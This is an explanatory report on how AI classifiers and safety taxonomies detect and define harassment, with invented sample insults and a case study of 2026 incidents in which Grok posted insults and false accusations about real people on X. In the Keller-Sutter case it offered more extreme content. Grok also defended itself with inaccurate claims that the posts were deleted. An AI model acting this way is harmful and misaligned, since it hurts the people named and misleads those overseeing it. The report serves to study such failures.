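# Harassment and insults written by language models: how classifiers detect abuse of a person and where they miss it

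## What harassment means here, and where a classifier sits in an AI system

In AI safety, harassment means language that attacks, demeans or torments a person or group. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write such language about real people, whether or not a user asks for it. The companies that run these models try to detect it with classifiers. A classifier is a model that takes a text and returns a score or label for each kind of harm on a list. This list, with its definitions, is called a taxonomy, and it often includes harassment alongside hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm.

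Researchers have studied online harassment less than some other kinds of harmful content. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 372 studies of language models and harmful content in *Guardians and Offenders*, and found that most of the work concerned slurs, stereotypes and profanity, which are easier to label. They also collected five earlier definitions of online harassment, three of which tie it to membership of a group or to traits such as race and disability, though many people would call such abuse hate speech. Lawmakers have not agreed on definitions either. *Addressing the gap between cyberbullying, cyberstalking and cyberharassment* (González Vidal and Murphy, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, reports calls for a legally binding definition of cyberbullying across the EU.

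### Insult, harassment, hate speech, threat, defamation

People often use these five words interchangeably. Martin Hale, an invented conductor of an amateur choir, can be the target in examples of all five.

A personal insult is a rude remark about someone, such as "Martin sings like a rusty gate." A remark can be an insult in any setting. Friends insult each other for fun, and a single insult may do no harm.

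Harassment is an attack that goes beyond rudeness to demean or torment someone. An example is "Nobody in this choir can stand you, Martin. Do us all a favour and stay at home." Legal definitions usually also refer to conduct over time. Under the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997*, which applies in England and Wales, harassing a person includes alarming them or causing them distress. Speech counts as conduct, and a "course of conduct" against one person requires at least two occasions. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women, as published by the Council of the European Union, requires member states to criminalise repeated online threats against a person. The same article covers joining others in public threats or insults that are likely to cause serious psychological harm.

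Classifiers work with something narrower, since they usually score only a piece of text. When a chatbot has just written that text, nobody has sent it to Martin yet, and he may never see it. A harassment flag on a chatbot's reply therefore means that the classifier judged the words to be of a harassing kind. It doesn't establish whether anyone has harassed anyone in the legal sense. Companies also word the category differently.

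The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a working definition of hate speech as communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, on the basis of religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, gender or another identity factor. It adds that international law has no universal definition. These traits are called protected characteristics when a rule singles them out. "Never let a Methodist run a choir, you can't trust those people" is a mild example of hate speech. The same remark aimed at Martin alone would still be hate speech if it attacked him for his religion.

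A threat announces harm, as in "Come on Thursday, Martin, and you'll go home with a broken arm." The U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) describes a true threat as a "serious expression" that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence, as opposed to a joke or hyperbole such as "I am going to kill you for showing up late". The defendant had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. Some imagined her death, and others were as ordinary as "Good morning sweetheart". The Court said that whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the recipient, not on the author's state of mind, but that a criminal conviction also requires proof that the author was at least reckless about how others would take it. This distinction suits classifiers because they can process the words but have no access to the author's state of mind.

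Defamation is a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. According to Justia's *Defamation Law*, the statement must reach at least one person besides its subject, and mere rudeness does not qualify. "Martin took £400 from the ticket money" contains no insulting word, but it is defamatory if he didn't take the money and the writer tells the rest of the choir that he did. Because the same sentence would not be defamatory if it were true, a classifier given only the sentence cannot determine whether it is defamation.

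A single message can fall under several of these headings. A note that calls Martin a thief, mocks his religion and tells him to watch his back belongs under all five. Zhang and colleagues also treat their categories of harm as overlapping, and many taxonomies allow more than one label per text.

### Directed or generalized, explicit or implicit

Researchers had the same problem with inconsistent labels well before chatbots. Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, noticed that projects on hate speech, cyberbullying and personal attacks gave similar messages contradictory labels. One team counted some messages as hate speech that another team considered merely offensive. Waseem and colleagues proposed replacing the labels with two questions. Does the abuse target a specific individual or entity, or a general category of people? And is it explicit in the words, or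 does the reader have to infer it?

Combining the two questions gives four categories. The explicit examples below are invented because the originals consist largely of slurs. The implicit examples come from the datasets Waseem and colleagues used.

| | Explicit abuse | Implicit abuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Directed** | "You're a fat, lying fraud, Martin." | "Hey Brendan, you look gorgeous today. What beauty salon did you visit?" |
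| **Generalized** | "Methodists are filthy liars, all of them." | "most of them come north and are good at just mowing lawns" |

Directed abuse, which includes cyberbullying, targets a specific person or organisation identified by a name, a username or a pronoun. Generalized abuse targets a whole category of people, such as an ethnic group or people of one sexual orientation.

The other distinction, between explicit and implicit abuse, resembles the one linguists draw between what a word denotes and what it connotes. Explicit abuse includes slurs, name-calling and open threats. Implicit abuse is obscured by sarcasm, ambiguity or an absence of rude words. Every word to Brendan is a compliment, and the taunt is presumably in saying such things to a boy or a man. In the last cell, only the context shows that "them" refers to an ethnic group. Even the kinds of terms in the explicit column are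 not always abuse, since Waseem and colleagues note that people also use abusive terms casually, or about themselves when they belong to the group that the term insults.

They expected implicit abuse to be harder to detect, for both human annotators and software. They also suspected that annotators agree more easily on directed abuse, because they can identify a victim and ask whether the words attack that person. They cite a cyberbullying study in which annotators agreed 93% of the time, and studies of harassment, offensive language and hate speech that reported agreement of roughly 0.60 to 0.80 on the kappa scale. These figures are not comparable, because kappa, unlike a raw percentage, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The explanation is still plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks.

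Some of the paper's practical advice, such as using keyword dictionaries to detect explicit abuse, is dated, but its grid has aged better. The rest of this report mostly covers the grid's two directed cells, where a language model writes, or helps a user write, something cruel about a particular person.

### One request, from prompt to consequences

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "Write a nasty poem about Martin Hale from my choir, so I can post it in the group chat." Several things can stop the poem, and only some of them are classifiers.

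The first is a check on the input. Amazon Bedrock, a service through which businesses use other companies' models, offers one called Guardrails. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the guardrail evaluates the prompt against each of the customer's policies in parallel. If it intervenes, the user receives a prepared message and the system discards the model's work on the request. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each detecting one type of harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes them as Claude models that the company has prompted or fine-tuned for the job. A language model that checks prompts and responses against a safety policy is called a guard model.

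An input check examines only the request, which can ask for abuse without being abusive itself. The prompt about Martin at least contains the word "nasty". A user who asked for "a funny, honest poem about Martin's conducting" would give the check almost nothing to detect.

The model itself then either writes the poem or declines. Its tendency to refuse comes from training, in which developers reward some kinds of response over others, not from a separate filter. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse requests that could meaningfully enable violence while still answering neutral questions about it, and says the line can be subtle. A classifier can also affect how the model replies. When one of Anthropic's classifiers detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, for instance, the system can add to Claude's existing instructions to steer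 the reply. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the reply altogether.

If the model does write something, a second check can examine the output, which contains the actual insults if there are any. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, explains how to get separate results for the user's input and the model's reply. The model generates its reply as normal, and the developer is supposed to look at the results before showing the reply to anyone. The scores arrive only once the whole output is finished, so if an application displays the reply as the model produces it, the user may have read the poem by then. The output check may also wrongly flag a refusal because it discusses the harmful content.

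What happens after a flag depends on policy. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a customer can block the content or record the detection without acting on it, which is useful for testing a filter before relying on it. OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. In its own product, ChatGPT, OpenAI usually responds with a warning or a blocked reply, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. It may also prevent the user from sharing the chat, and it reserves bans for egregious behaviour.

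Trained reviewers at OpenAI look at some flagged conversations, along with the surrounding context and any pattern over time, because the company says automated systems may detect a signal but miss intent or nuance. Reviewers can dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user. The company notifies the police if a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* adds that severity and repeat violations affect the penalty, and that users can appeal. Anthropic also issues warnings and, in severe cases, closes accounts.

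All of this comes from the companies' own descriptions of their systems, and their examples are mostly about violence, malware and spam. OpenAI lists harassment among the uses it may prohibit. Still, a request for a mean poem about a choir conductor would more likely lead to a refusal, a warning or the poem itself than to a review.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A typical classifier starts with a score rather than a yes or no. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a moderation model that returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category, plus one overall flag. Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more confidence that the text or image belongs in the category. In the example in OpenAI's guide, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the model flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not.

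The system flags a text when its score is above a cut-off called the threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson in its machine-learning course, advises against a threshold of 0.5 when one kind of mistake is worse than the other or when one class is much rarer. A threshold can also be based on the severity of the content instead of the classifier's confidence. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes a system that sorts content into four levels of severity (safe, low, medium and high) and by default filters content rated medium or high.

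Ten invented messages, with invented scores, show what a threshold does.

| Message | Abusive? | Score | Flagged at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're a pathetic liar, Martin, and everyone knows it." | Yes | 0.96 | Yes |
| "Shut up, you useless clown." | Yes | 0.91 | Yes |
| "He called me a worthless idiot. How do I report him?" | No | 0.78 | Yes |
| "Happy birthday, you absolute idiot. Love you!" | No | 0.62 | Yes |
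| "Would anyone even notice if you stopped coming, Martin?" | Yes | 0.55 | Yes |
| "Martin's concert was under-rehearsed and far too long." | No | 0.31 | No |
| "This printer is garbage." | No | 0.22 | No |
| "So good of Martin to join us. We'd missed the smell." | Yes | 0.14 | No |
| "Can we move rehearsal to Tuesday?" | No | 0.01 | No |
| "The altos were lovely last night." | No | 0.01 | No |

The classifier flags three of the four abusive messages. It misses the remark about the smell, which is a false negative. It also flags two harmless messages, a request for help and a birthday greeting, which are false positives.

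Precision is the share of flagged texts that are abusive, here three out of five, or 60%. Recall is the share of abusive texts that the classifier flags, here three out of four, or 75%. Google explains that improving one tends to worsen the other, because a higher threshold usually means fewer false positives and more false negatives. With the threshold at 0.9, the classifier flags only the two most blatant insults, so precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 50%. At 0.1, it flags all four abusive messages and four harmless ones, so recall is 100% and precision is 50%. To summarize performance across all thresholds in one number, researchers often use the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC.

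Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is less useful. If one message in a hundred were abusive, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

Which error matters more depends on what a flag does. If it blocks the reply, a false positive cuts off someone who is trying to report an abuser, which argues for a high threshold. If it only sends the conversation to human review, a lower threshold may work, as long as there are enough reviewers. But no threshold sorts these ten messages correctly. The request for help scores higher than two of the abusive messages, and any threshold low enough to catch the remark about the smell also catches a bad review and a complaint about a printer. To separate them, the classifier would have to score all the abusive messages above the others.

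## How chatbots come to insult named people

Even a classifier that ranks every message correctly won't stop insults if the chatbot's developer has chosen to allow them. Developers make that choice when they train a model to refuse some requests, write rules for users, and decide whether to offer settings that allow coarse language. In 2026 the results of these choices were easiest to see on the social network X, where users can ask the chatbot Grok to insult somebody and Grok posts its answer publicly.

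### What developers want the model to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its strictest commitments, the red-line principles, concern harms such as genocide, weapons of mass destruction and child abuse. Insults rank far below these. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, an earlier version had a rule against abuse that was separate from the rule against hateful content about protected groups.

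Whether an OpenAI model should write abuse when a user asks for it depends on the level of authority of the rule against abuse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every rule and instruction has such a level, and that the model should follow the higher-ranking one when two conflict. No user or developer can override the hard rules, which cover catastrophic risks, physical harm and breaking the law, among other things. Other rules are defaults, which the model follows until somebody asks for something different. OpenAI ranks the rule against abuse below the hard rules, so the model should generally agree if a user asks for a roast, a string of comic insults about themselves.

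That user has agreed to be the target, but Martin Hale, the invented choir conductor, has not. A nasty poem in the choir's group chat would embarrass him in front of people he knows. OpenAI's example doesn't settle what the model should do with a request like that. The hard rule about breaking the law might apply, but the answer would then depend on the country, because only some countries punish insults as crimes.

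Models also don't always behave as their developers intend. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so training can lag behind it. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and no training covers every situation users come up with. A model may therefore insult someone the rules were supposed to protect, or refuse a request for a harmless joke.

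Product settings can further loosen a chatbot's restrictions. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports that Grok's voice mode offers personalities such as "therapist", "unhinged" and "sexy", and that Grok's moderation appears limited compared with that of some other chatbots. Grok's stricter setting, Kids Mode, seems not to work well. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that rates media for families, found that Grok still responded inappropriately to "edgy" or "offensive" inputs in this mode.

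### What users may ask for

The Model Spec describes the model's behaviour, while usage policies are rules for the people who use it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using the company's services for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation". The policy doesn't define harassment or mention roasts, mockery or satire. The closest clause forbids users from shaming minors for their body type or appearance. The ban on harassment isn't new, since it isn't among the latest changes listed in OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026).

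Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific. It forbids using Claude to "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass, or celebrate the suffering of individuals", or to coordinate the harassment of a person or group. Taken literally, this would rule out the poem about Martin and most roasts of anyone who hasn't agreed to one. Anthropic exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction, but only in a clause about impersonation. A comedian who wants a cruel sketch about a prime minister therefore has no express permission, although Anthropic may not enforce the rule that strictly.

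Grok's developer, xAI, now operates under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective from August, bans defaming, stalking or doxing people (publishing their private details) and depicting them in a defamatory manner or a false light. It doesn't name harassment, bullying or insults, although a general ban on "illegal, harmful, or abusive activities" could cover them. The same clause in xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) referred only to illegal activities. The 2026 policy still gives users little beyond the word "abusive" to judge whether a crude but truthful insult is allowed.

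SpaceXSI warns in its *Terms of Service* (2026) that Grok may respond with coarse language and crude humour if users choose certain features or write coarsely themselves, and it makes users responsible for the output. But these terms don't cover Grok on X, where all the incidents below happened and users have to agree to X's own terms instead.

None of these policies physically prevents a model from writing an insult. That still depends on its training and on any filters around it.

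### The Grok cases of 2026

In early January, José Ramón López Beltrán, a son of the former Mexican president Andrés Manuel López Obrador, accused Grok of "automated harassment" after it posted insults about him on X at a user's request. The OECD's *AI System Grok on X Generates Insults Against Mexican Ex-President's Son*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, collects the Mexican press coverage. According to its headlines and summaries, Grok called López Beltrán a "nepo baby" and insulted his body, and he demanded an apology and a technical explanation from X. Grok replied that it had produced hypothetical satire because a user asked for it.

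Software wrote the summaries in that database, so the details are less certain than the complaint itself. It also classified the articles inconsistently, with nearly all listed as reports of actual harm and one as a public controversy in which no harm had met the database's criteria.

Two months later, asking Grok for "vulgar" posts became a trend. Reason's *Users Made Grok Post Offensive Soccer Jokes* (2026) describes two requests from the weekend of 7 and 8 March. One user asked Grok for a vulgar post about Liverpool fans and the Hillsborough and Heysel stadium disasters, and told it not to hold back. Grok blamed Liverpool supporters for Hillsborough, the 1989 crowd crush that killed 97 of them. The police had also blamed the supporters at first. Elliott's *Elon Musk's Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend* recounts how families campaigned against that story for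 decades. New inquests in 2016 returned a finding of unlawful killing.

A user asked Grok to "vulgarly roast the brother killer Diogo Jota". Jota, a Liverpool forward, had died with his brother, André Silva, in a car crash in July 2025. Grok followed the prompt and accused Jota of murdering his brother.

Grok also wrote offensive posts about other clubs' disasters. When an account with Celtic branding asked for a vulgar post about Rangers, Celtic's Glasgow rivals, Grok blamed Rangers for the 1971 Ibrox disaster. Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* states that Manchester United reported posts about the 1958 Munich air crash, which killed 23 people. *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (Carroll, 2026) reports that Sky News also found profane posts disparaging Islam and Hinduism.

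When people objected, Grok generated defences of its own posts. Inside World Football's *Grok's offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* quotes one that attributed the posts entirely to users who had explicitly asked for vulgar roasts, and added, "I follow prompts to deliver without added censorship." A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it behaved that way. The same defence also stated that the posts were gone from X, but the article's headline reports that X still hadn't deleted all of them.

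In another reply, Grok wrote that the Hillsborough post wasn't hate speech under UK law because football fans aren't a protected group. This has some merit under the usual definitions of hate speech, but a post can be harassing or illegal without being hate speech. The Protection from Harassment Act doesn't require a protected characteristic, and Elliott notes that British prosecutors have pursued fans for "tragedy chanting", or mocking disasters such as Hillsborough. Grok dismissed that comparison, writing that its own post was exaggerated banter that a user had requested.

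X responded differently from its chatbot. On Monday 9 March, its head of global government affairs, Wifredo Fernández, told a committee of British MPs that there had been "some unacceptable responses". He said X had acted on the posts and that its engineers were working to prevent a repeat. Sky Sports noticed that Grok no longer responded to some requests for vulgar comments, possibly because its developers had blocked certain terms.

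The following day, a user in Switzerland asked Grok to roast the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, who had held the country's rotating presidency in 2025. In the prompt, quoted in The Next Web's *A former Swiss president just filed criminal charges over AI-generated abuse* (2026), the user called her "Federal Councillor KKS, my favourite chick" and asked for crude street language. Grok responded with expletives about Keller-Sutter and her work. According to Hirt and Luthi's *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post*, it then generated a question about whether the user wanted something more extreme or a different target.

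That offer weakens the defence that Grok merely carries out requests. The user had asked for one vulgar roast of one person, and Grok suggested going further. By 12 March the user had deleted the chat and the post. He told the newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger* that it had been a "harmless technical exercise" to see what Grok could do.

### The complaint in Bern and the British investigation

On 20 March, Keller-Sutter filed a criminal complaint with the Bern public prosecutor against "persons unknown" for defamation and insult. According to The Next Web, the complaint is worded this way because nobody could identify the user beyond a screen name, but he evidently spoke to a newspaper, and Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister files digital abuse complaint against AI chatbot Grok* describes him as a Swiss pensioner. The wording also allows prosecutors to investigate others. Keller-Sutter's spokesperson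 said they should examine whether the people responsible at X had made Grok available knowing, or even intending, that users could commit crimes with it, or had breached a duty of care.

The case against the user looks more straightforward than the case against the platform. Monika Simmler, a professor of criminal law at the University of St Gallen, sees a good chance of prosecuting people who write such prompts, even if they later delete the posts, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister sues 'misogynistic' Grok*. Hirt and Luthi report that under Swiss law a person responsible for publication who intentionally fails to prevent the release of offensive material can face up to three years in prison or a fine. Prosecutors would have to identify such a person at X and show that the failure was intentional.

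Two American cases summarized by The Next Web offer limited help because they concerned false statements of fact rather than abuse that a user had requested. Meta settled a 2025 lawsuit from Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist whom its AI had wrongly linked to the storming of the US Capitol. A Georgia court dismissed a radio host's claim against OpenAI over things ChatGPT had made up about him.

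Bern prosecutors have since confirmed that they opened an investigation for insult and defamation, according to Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister's chatbot misogyny complaint*. The case was still under investigation in the latest reports.

In Britain, a government spokesperson called the football posts "sickening and irresponsible" and pointed to the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from illegal content. The media regulator, Ofcom, was already investigating X, but it had opened that case over sexual images on 12 January, two months before the football posts. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), which gives these details, doesn't mention the football posts. The investigation was still open at its last update, on 14 October, when Ofcom said it would concentrate on X's duties concerning illegal content.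 Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Even if Ofcom did take up the football posts, it would have to consider whether they were illegal, because under those duties it isn't enough for a post to be sickening.

### The free-speech objection

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that Grok is just a tool and that it makes no sense to hold X responsible for what users tell Grok to write. It also argues that users should be free to make tasteless posts, and cites a figure from *The Times* that British police arrest an average of 33 people a day over offensive online messages.

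The argument that Grok is only a tool is the weaker part. Grok needed a prompt, but unlike a pen, it can offer to write something nastier. Its developer also decides which prompts it refuses, and other developers have written rules against requests of this kind.

The argument about users is more serious, especially when the target is a politician. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a researcher at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, told Swissinfo that free speech also protects offensive and shocking statements, and that this matters particularly for political speech. He sees the Swiss complaint as part of a trend of politicians responding to AI by calling for tighter rules. He also cited Turkey, which partially blocked Grok after it generated insults about President Erdogan.

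Calvet-Bademunt said that whether Swiss law protects the post about Keller-Sutter would depend on the details. The finance ministry answers that vulgar insults fall outside freedom of expression and are a crime in Switzerland. That may describe the law accurately enough, but a critic could accept it and still think the law should change.

Refusing to write an insult for someone is also different from punishing them for it. If ChatGPT refuses to produce a vulgar poem about a minister, the user can still write one. Many Americans seem to agree. Swissinfo reports survey results from Calvet-Bademunt's think tank in which around 60% of Americans in 2024 thought free expression should cover insults to minorities, but only a minority thought AI models should be able to generate content offensive to their own religion or the US flag. The questions aren't identical, so the gap is only suggestive.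 Still, someone can oppose the prosecution in Bern and also think Grok should have refused.

### Measuring refusal

These incidents show that a chatbot can write an insult, but not how often it would refuse to. SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that Xie and colleagues released in 2024, was an early attempt to measure this. It contains 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics, one of which is personal insults. The tested model responds to each request, and a second model judges whether the response fulfils the request or refuses it. Xie and colleagues also rewrote the requests in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings and other languages, to check whether models still refused when the wording changed.

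Xie and colleagues used only ten requests for insults, so each answer moves the refusal rate by ten percentage points. The models they tested are also long out of date.

In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that covers as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI reports broad improvement across its models over time, and notes that part of the gain comes from judging older models by newer rules. Complying with the Model Spec sometimes means writing an insult, such as when a model roasts a willing user. A test that rewarded refusal of every insult would mark that answer as a failure.

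A single refusal rate for insults is hard to interpret. A low rate could mean the model helps people bully others, or that most of the requests came from users asking for a joke about themselves. To tell these apart, a test would have to keep the wording the same and vary the target, using for example the user, a willing friend, a minister, and someone named Martin.

### When the product permits the insult

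In the March cases, users openly asked for vulgarity, often named the target, and got expletives back. A harassment classifier would probably have flagged most of the results, since such open abuse is the easiest kind to detect. But a flag would have stopped a post only if someone at the company had decided that flagged posts should be blocked. If a product permits vulgar roasts of real people, the poem about Martin will still reach the choir even if the classifier gives it a score of 0.99.

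This makes the Grok posts look mainly like a failure of policy, which a more sensitive detector would not have fixed. The Next Web describes Grok's lighter restrictions as a deliberate design choice, which Elon Musk has marketed as a commitment to free expression. If some requests stopped working after the complaints began, as Sky Sports suspected, that also suggests the company was able to block them.

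The evidence isn't conclusive. Fernández called the responses unacceptable, so X may have had a rule against them that it failed to enforce. The roast of Keller-Sutter, a day after he spoke, could have happened with or without such a rule. For example, a hurried block on English words would have done little to stop a request in German. But even then, X would have needed a working rule against open abuse in more than one language, rather than the ability to recognize a subtle insult.

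The false accusations in the March posts are a partial exception. Without the swearing, the claim that Liverpool fans caused the Hillsborough disaster could pass for a sentence from a history book. A classifier that judged only tone would be unlikely to flag it, but one that could check it against the findings of the 2016 inquests might. Detection also matters more when nobody has openly asked for abuse, as with the AI agent that attacked a software maintainer (discussed in a later section). In such cases, a company with a clear rule against harassment can still fail to notice that its model has broken it.

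## How safety taxonomies define the harassment category

A classifier can flag a text only under a category in its taxonomy, so a company that wants to block open insults has to define them first. Companies define them differently. Most of the main taxonomies prohibit crude insults to a private person, but the taxonomy for Meta's guard model, Llama Guard, explicitly allows them.

The disagreement is partly due to how organisations write their taxonomies. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) complain in *POLY-GUARD* that each organisation devises its own, usually without tying it to laws or online platforms' conduct rules.

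### The current definitions

OpenAI's moderation guide defines harassment as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target". The definition is circular because it doesn't explain "harassing", but the target can clearly be anyone. A subcategory, harassment/threatening, covers harassment that also includes violence or serious harm.

Google has several definitions of harassment. The *Model Page* for ShieldGemma, Google's family of guard models that anyone can download, defines it as "malicious, intimidating, bullying, or abusive content targeting another individual". The examples include physical threats and the denial of tragic events, although such denial needn't target any individual.

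Developers who use Gemini, Google's main family of models, can also switch on a harassment filter. Google's guides define the category in three different ways. *Safety settings*, the guide to the Gemini API, describes it as abusive or threatening content, or content "intended to bully, torment, or ridicule", and doesn't mention a target. *Safety and content filters*, the guide for cloud customers, limits it to comments about "another individual". *Understand and configure safety settings*, the guide for app developers, describes the target as "an individual or identity".

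In an earlier version of its Gemini API guide, Google defined harassment as negative comments about identity or protected attributes, and hate speech as anything rude, disrespectful or profane. A racist remark would therefore have counted as harassment and a merely rude one as hate speech, which is roughly the reverse of the usual meanings.

Amazon Bedrock has a filter called Insults instead of a harassment category. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig* defines insults as "demeaning, humiliating, mocking, insulting, or belittling language", also known as bullying. The definition doesn't mention a target or a trait, so taken literally it would cover "This printer is garbage." A separate Violence filter covers threats of physical harm.

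Llama Guard's categories come from a list by MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks. Neither list includes harassment, bullying or insults. The nearest category is hate, which covers only attacks based on people's sensitive personal characteristics. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the 12 hazards for which MLCommons tests chatbots. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 14 categories for Llama Guard 3, adding elections and the abuse of code interpreters. Llama Guard 4 has the same 14, and NVIDIA, which hosts the model, describes them as based on the MLCommons taxonomy.

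NVIDIA's own taxonomy, presented in *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), is far more detailed. The paper describes a dataset of about 34,000 prompts and conversations for training guard models. Parts of its harassment definition resemble workplace policy, with references to "Age (40+)" and statutory leave. Other parts are plainer and cover bullying, "rude or insulting comments" about an individual, and humiliating someone whether or not a protected characteristic is involved. Threats and profanity have their own categories, and NVIDIA kept both, along with harassment, in a later guard model.

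Alibaba's guard model, Qwen3Guard, instead puts harassment in a broad category called Unethical Acts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) also includes insults, threats, defamation, hate speech, stereotypes, extremism and much else in this category. The definition ends with other behaviour that is unethical "while not illegal", although many countries punish threats and defamation.

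| Taxonomy | Must the target be a person? | Must a protected characteristic be involved? | Are threats separate? | Where does a false accusation go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | No, any target counts | No | Yes, in a subcategory | No category for it |
| ShieldGemma | Yes, "another individual" | No | No, physical threats are harassment | No category for it |
| Gemini API | Not stated | No | No, threats are harassment | No category for it |
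| Amazon Bedrock (Insults) | Not stated | No | Yes, physical threats go under Violence | No category for it |
| MLCommons and Llama Guard | No harassment category; hate concerns people | Yes, for hate | Yes, mainly under Nonviolent Crimes | Defamation, if verifiably false |
| Aegis 2.0 | Mostly, since nearly every clause concerns an individual | No | Yes, under Threat | No category for it; perhaps misinformation |
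| Qwen3Guard | Not stated | No | No, they share a category with insults | Unethical Acts; some go under Politically Sensitive Topics |

A false accusation can still be flagged when a taxonomy has no defamation category. "Martin stole from us, the worthless little rat" would count as harassment under most of these definitions because of the abuse in it, but a politely worded version might not.

### One insult under each definition

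Suppose a chatbot writes, "Martin Hale is a talentless arsehole with a face like boiled ham." This is crude but contains no threat, factual accusation or mention of a protected characteristic. A second sentence, "Choir conductors are talentless arseholes", has the same tone but insults a whole profession. The verdicts below are based on the wording of each definition, and the actual classifiers might give different ones.

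| Taxonomy | The insult to Martin | The insult to choir conductors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Harassment | Harassment |
| ShieldGemma | Harassment | Not covered |
| Gemini API | Harassment, as ridicule | Probably harassment |
| Amazon Bedrock | Insults | Insults |
| MLCommons and Llama Guard | Permitted | Permitted |
| Aegis 2.0 | Harassment and profanity | Probably only profanity |
| Qwen3Guard | Unethical Acts | Unethical Acts |

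MLCommons deliberately allows some insults. Under its hate rule, a chatbot's response may "demean or dehumanize people" on any basis other than sensitive personal characteristics. Ghosh and colleagues give profession, political affiliation and criminal history as examples of permitted bases. The sentence about choir conductors is nearly a perfect example of what the rule allows.

The other MLCommons categories cover several serious forms of harassment, but none clearly covers a plain personal insult like the one to Martin. Defamation doesn't apply because the claim that his face resembles boiled ham can't be verified. Nonviolent Crimes includes threats, intimidation and psychological abuse, but only covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse such crimes. A plan for sending Martin anonymous messages every night for a month might qualify, but one rude sentence almost certainly wouldn't.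 Sexual harassment falls under Sex-Related Crimes, and urging Martin to kill himself would fall under Suicide and Self-Harm.

The refusal benchmark *SORRY-Bench* makes a similar distinction between words and conduct but covers both. Its hate speech category has separate topics for personal insults, insults to social groups, threats and libel. Harassment is a topic under crimes and torts (civil wrongs), where it means behaviour that threatens or harasses people or invades their privacy.

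### Chess players and other groups

OpenAI's hate category covers only attacks based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste. OpenAI classifies hateful content about any other group, such as chess players, as harassment.

Without this rule, "Chess players are vermin" would count as neither harassment nor hate, since it doesn't attack an individual or a protected group. ShieldGemma seems to have that gap, because its harassment guideline requires an individual target and its hate guideline requires a protected attribute or identity. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, takes the same approach as OpenAI. It forbids degrading insults to "individuals or non-protected groups" and has a separate rule on hate. Under OpenAI's rule or *UniSAFE*'s, abuse of football fans would still be harassment, so Grok's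 defence that they aren't a protected group would fail.

The boundary between harassment and hate speech also depends on which characteristics a taxonomy protects. Calling Martin "a useless old fossil" is partly an insult about his age. ShieldGemma's hate guideline includes age, so the remark could be hate speech as well as harassment. OpenAI's hate category doesn't include age, so the remark could only be harassment. The sample prompt on ShieldGemma's page uses a shorter definition of hate, with the same eight traits as OpenAI's. A developer who copied it would leave out age and might not notice.

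Meta's older Llama Guard 2 listed serious disease as a protected characteristic, but not age. It also had no harassment category that could have covered the remark about the fossil.

MLCommons annotators have to decide only whether a response is unacceptable under any hazard, not which one, so the boundaries between categories matter less than what the list covers as a whole. Those boundaries matter a good deal to a developer who sets a separate threshold for each category. For example, an app that blocks hate but tolerates harassment would allow abuse of chess players, which OpenAI's definitions classify as harassment.

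### False accusations

MLCommons has the most precise rule on defamation. A response is unacceptable if it is both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. Damaging information that appears to be true is acceptable, so the rule allows ordinary reporting on matters such as a politician's criminal conviction.

Requiring that a falsehood be verifiable leaves private people the least protected. An annotator can check a claim that a famous politician went to prison. "Martin took £400 from the ticket money" is much harder to check, because no newspaper has written about his choir's accounts. The claim could be false and seriously harm Martin, but an annotator following the rule might still have to allow it.

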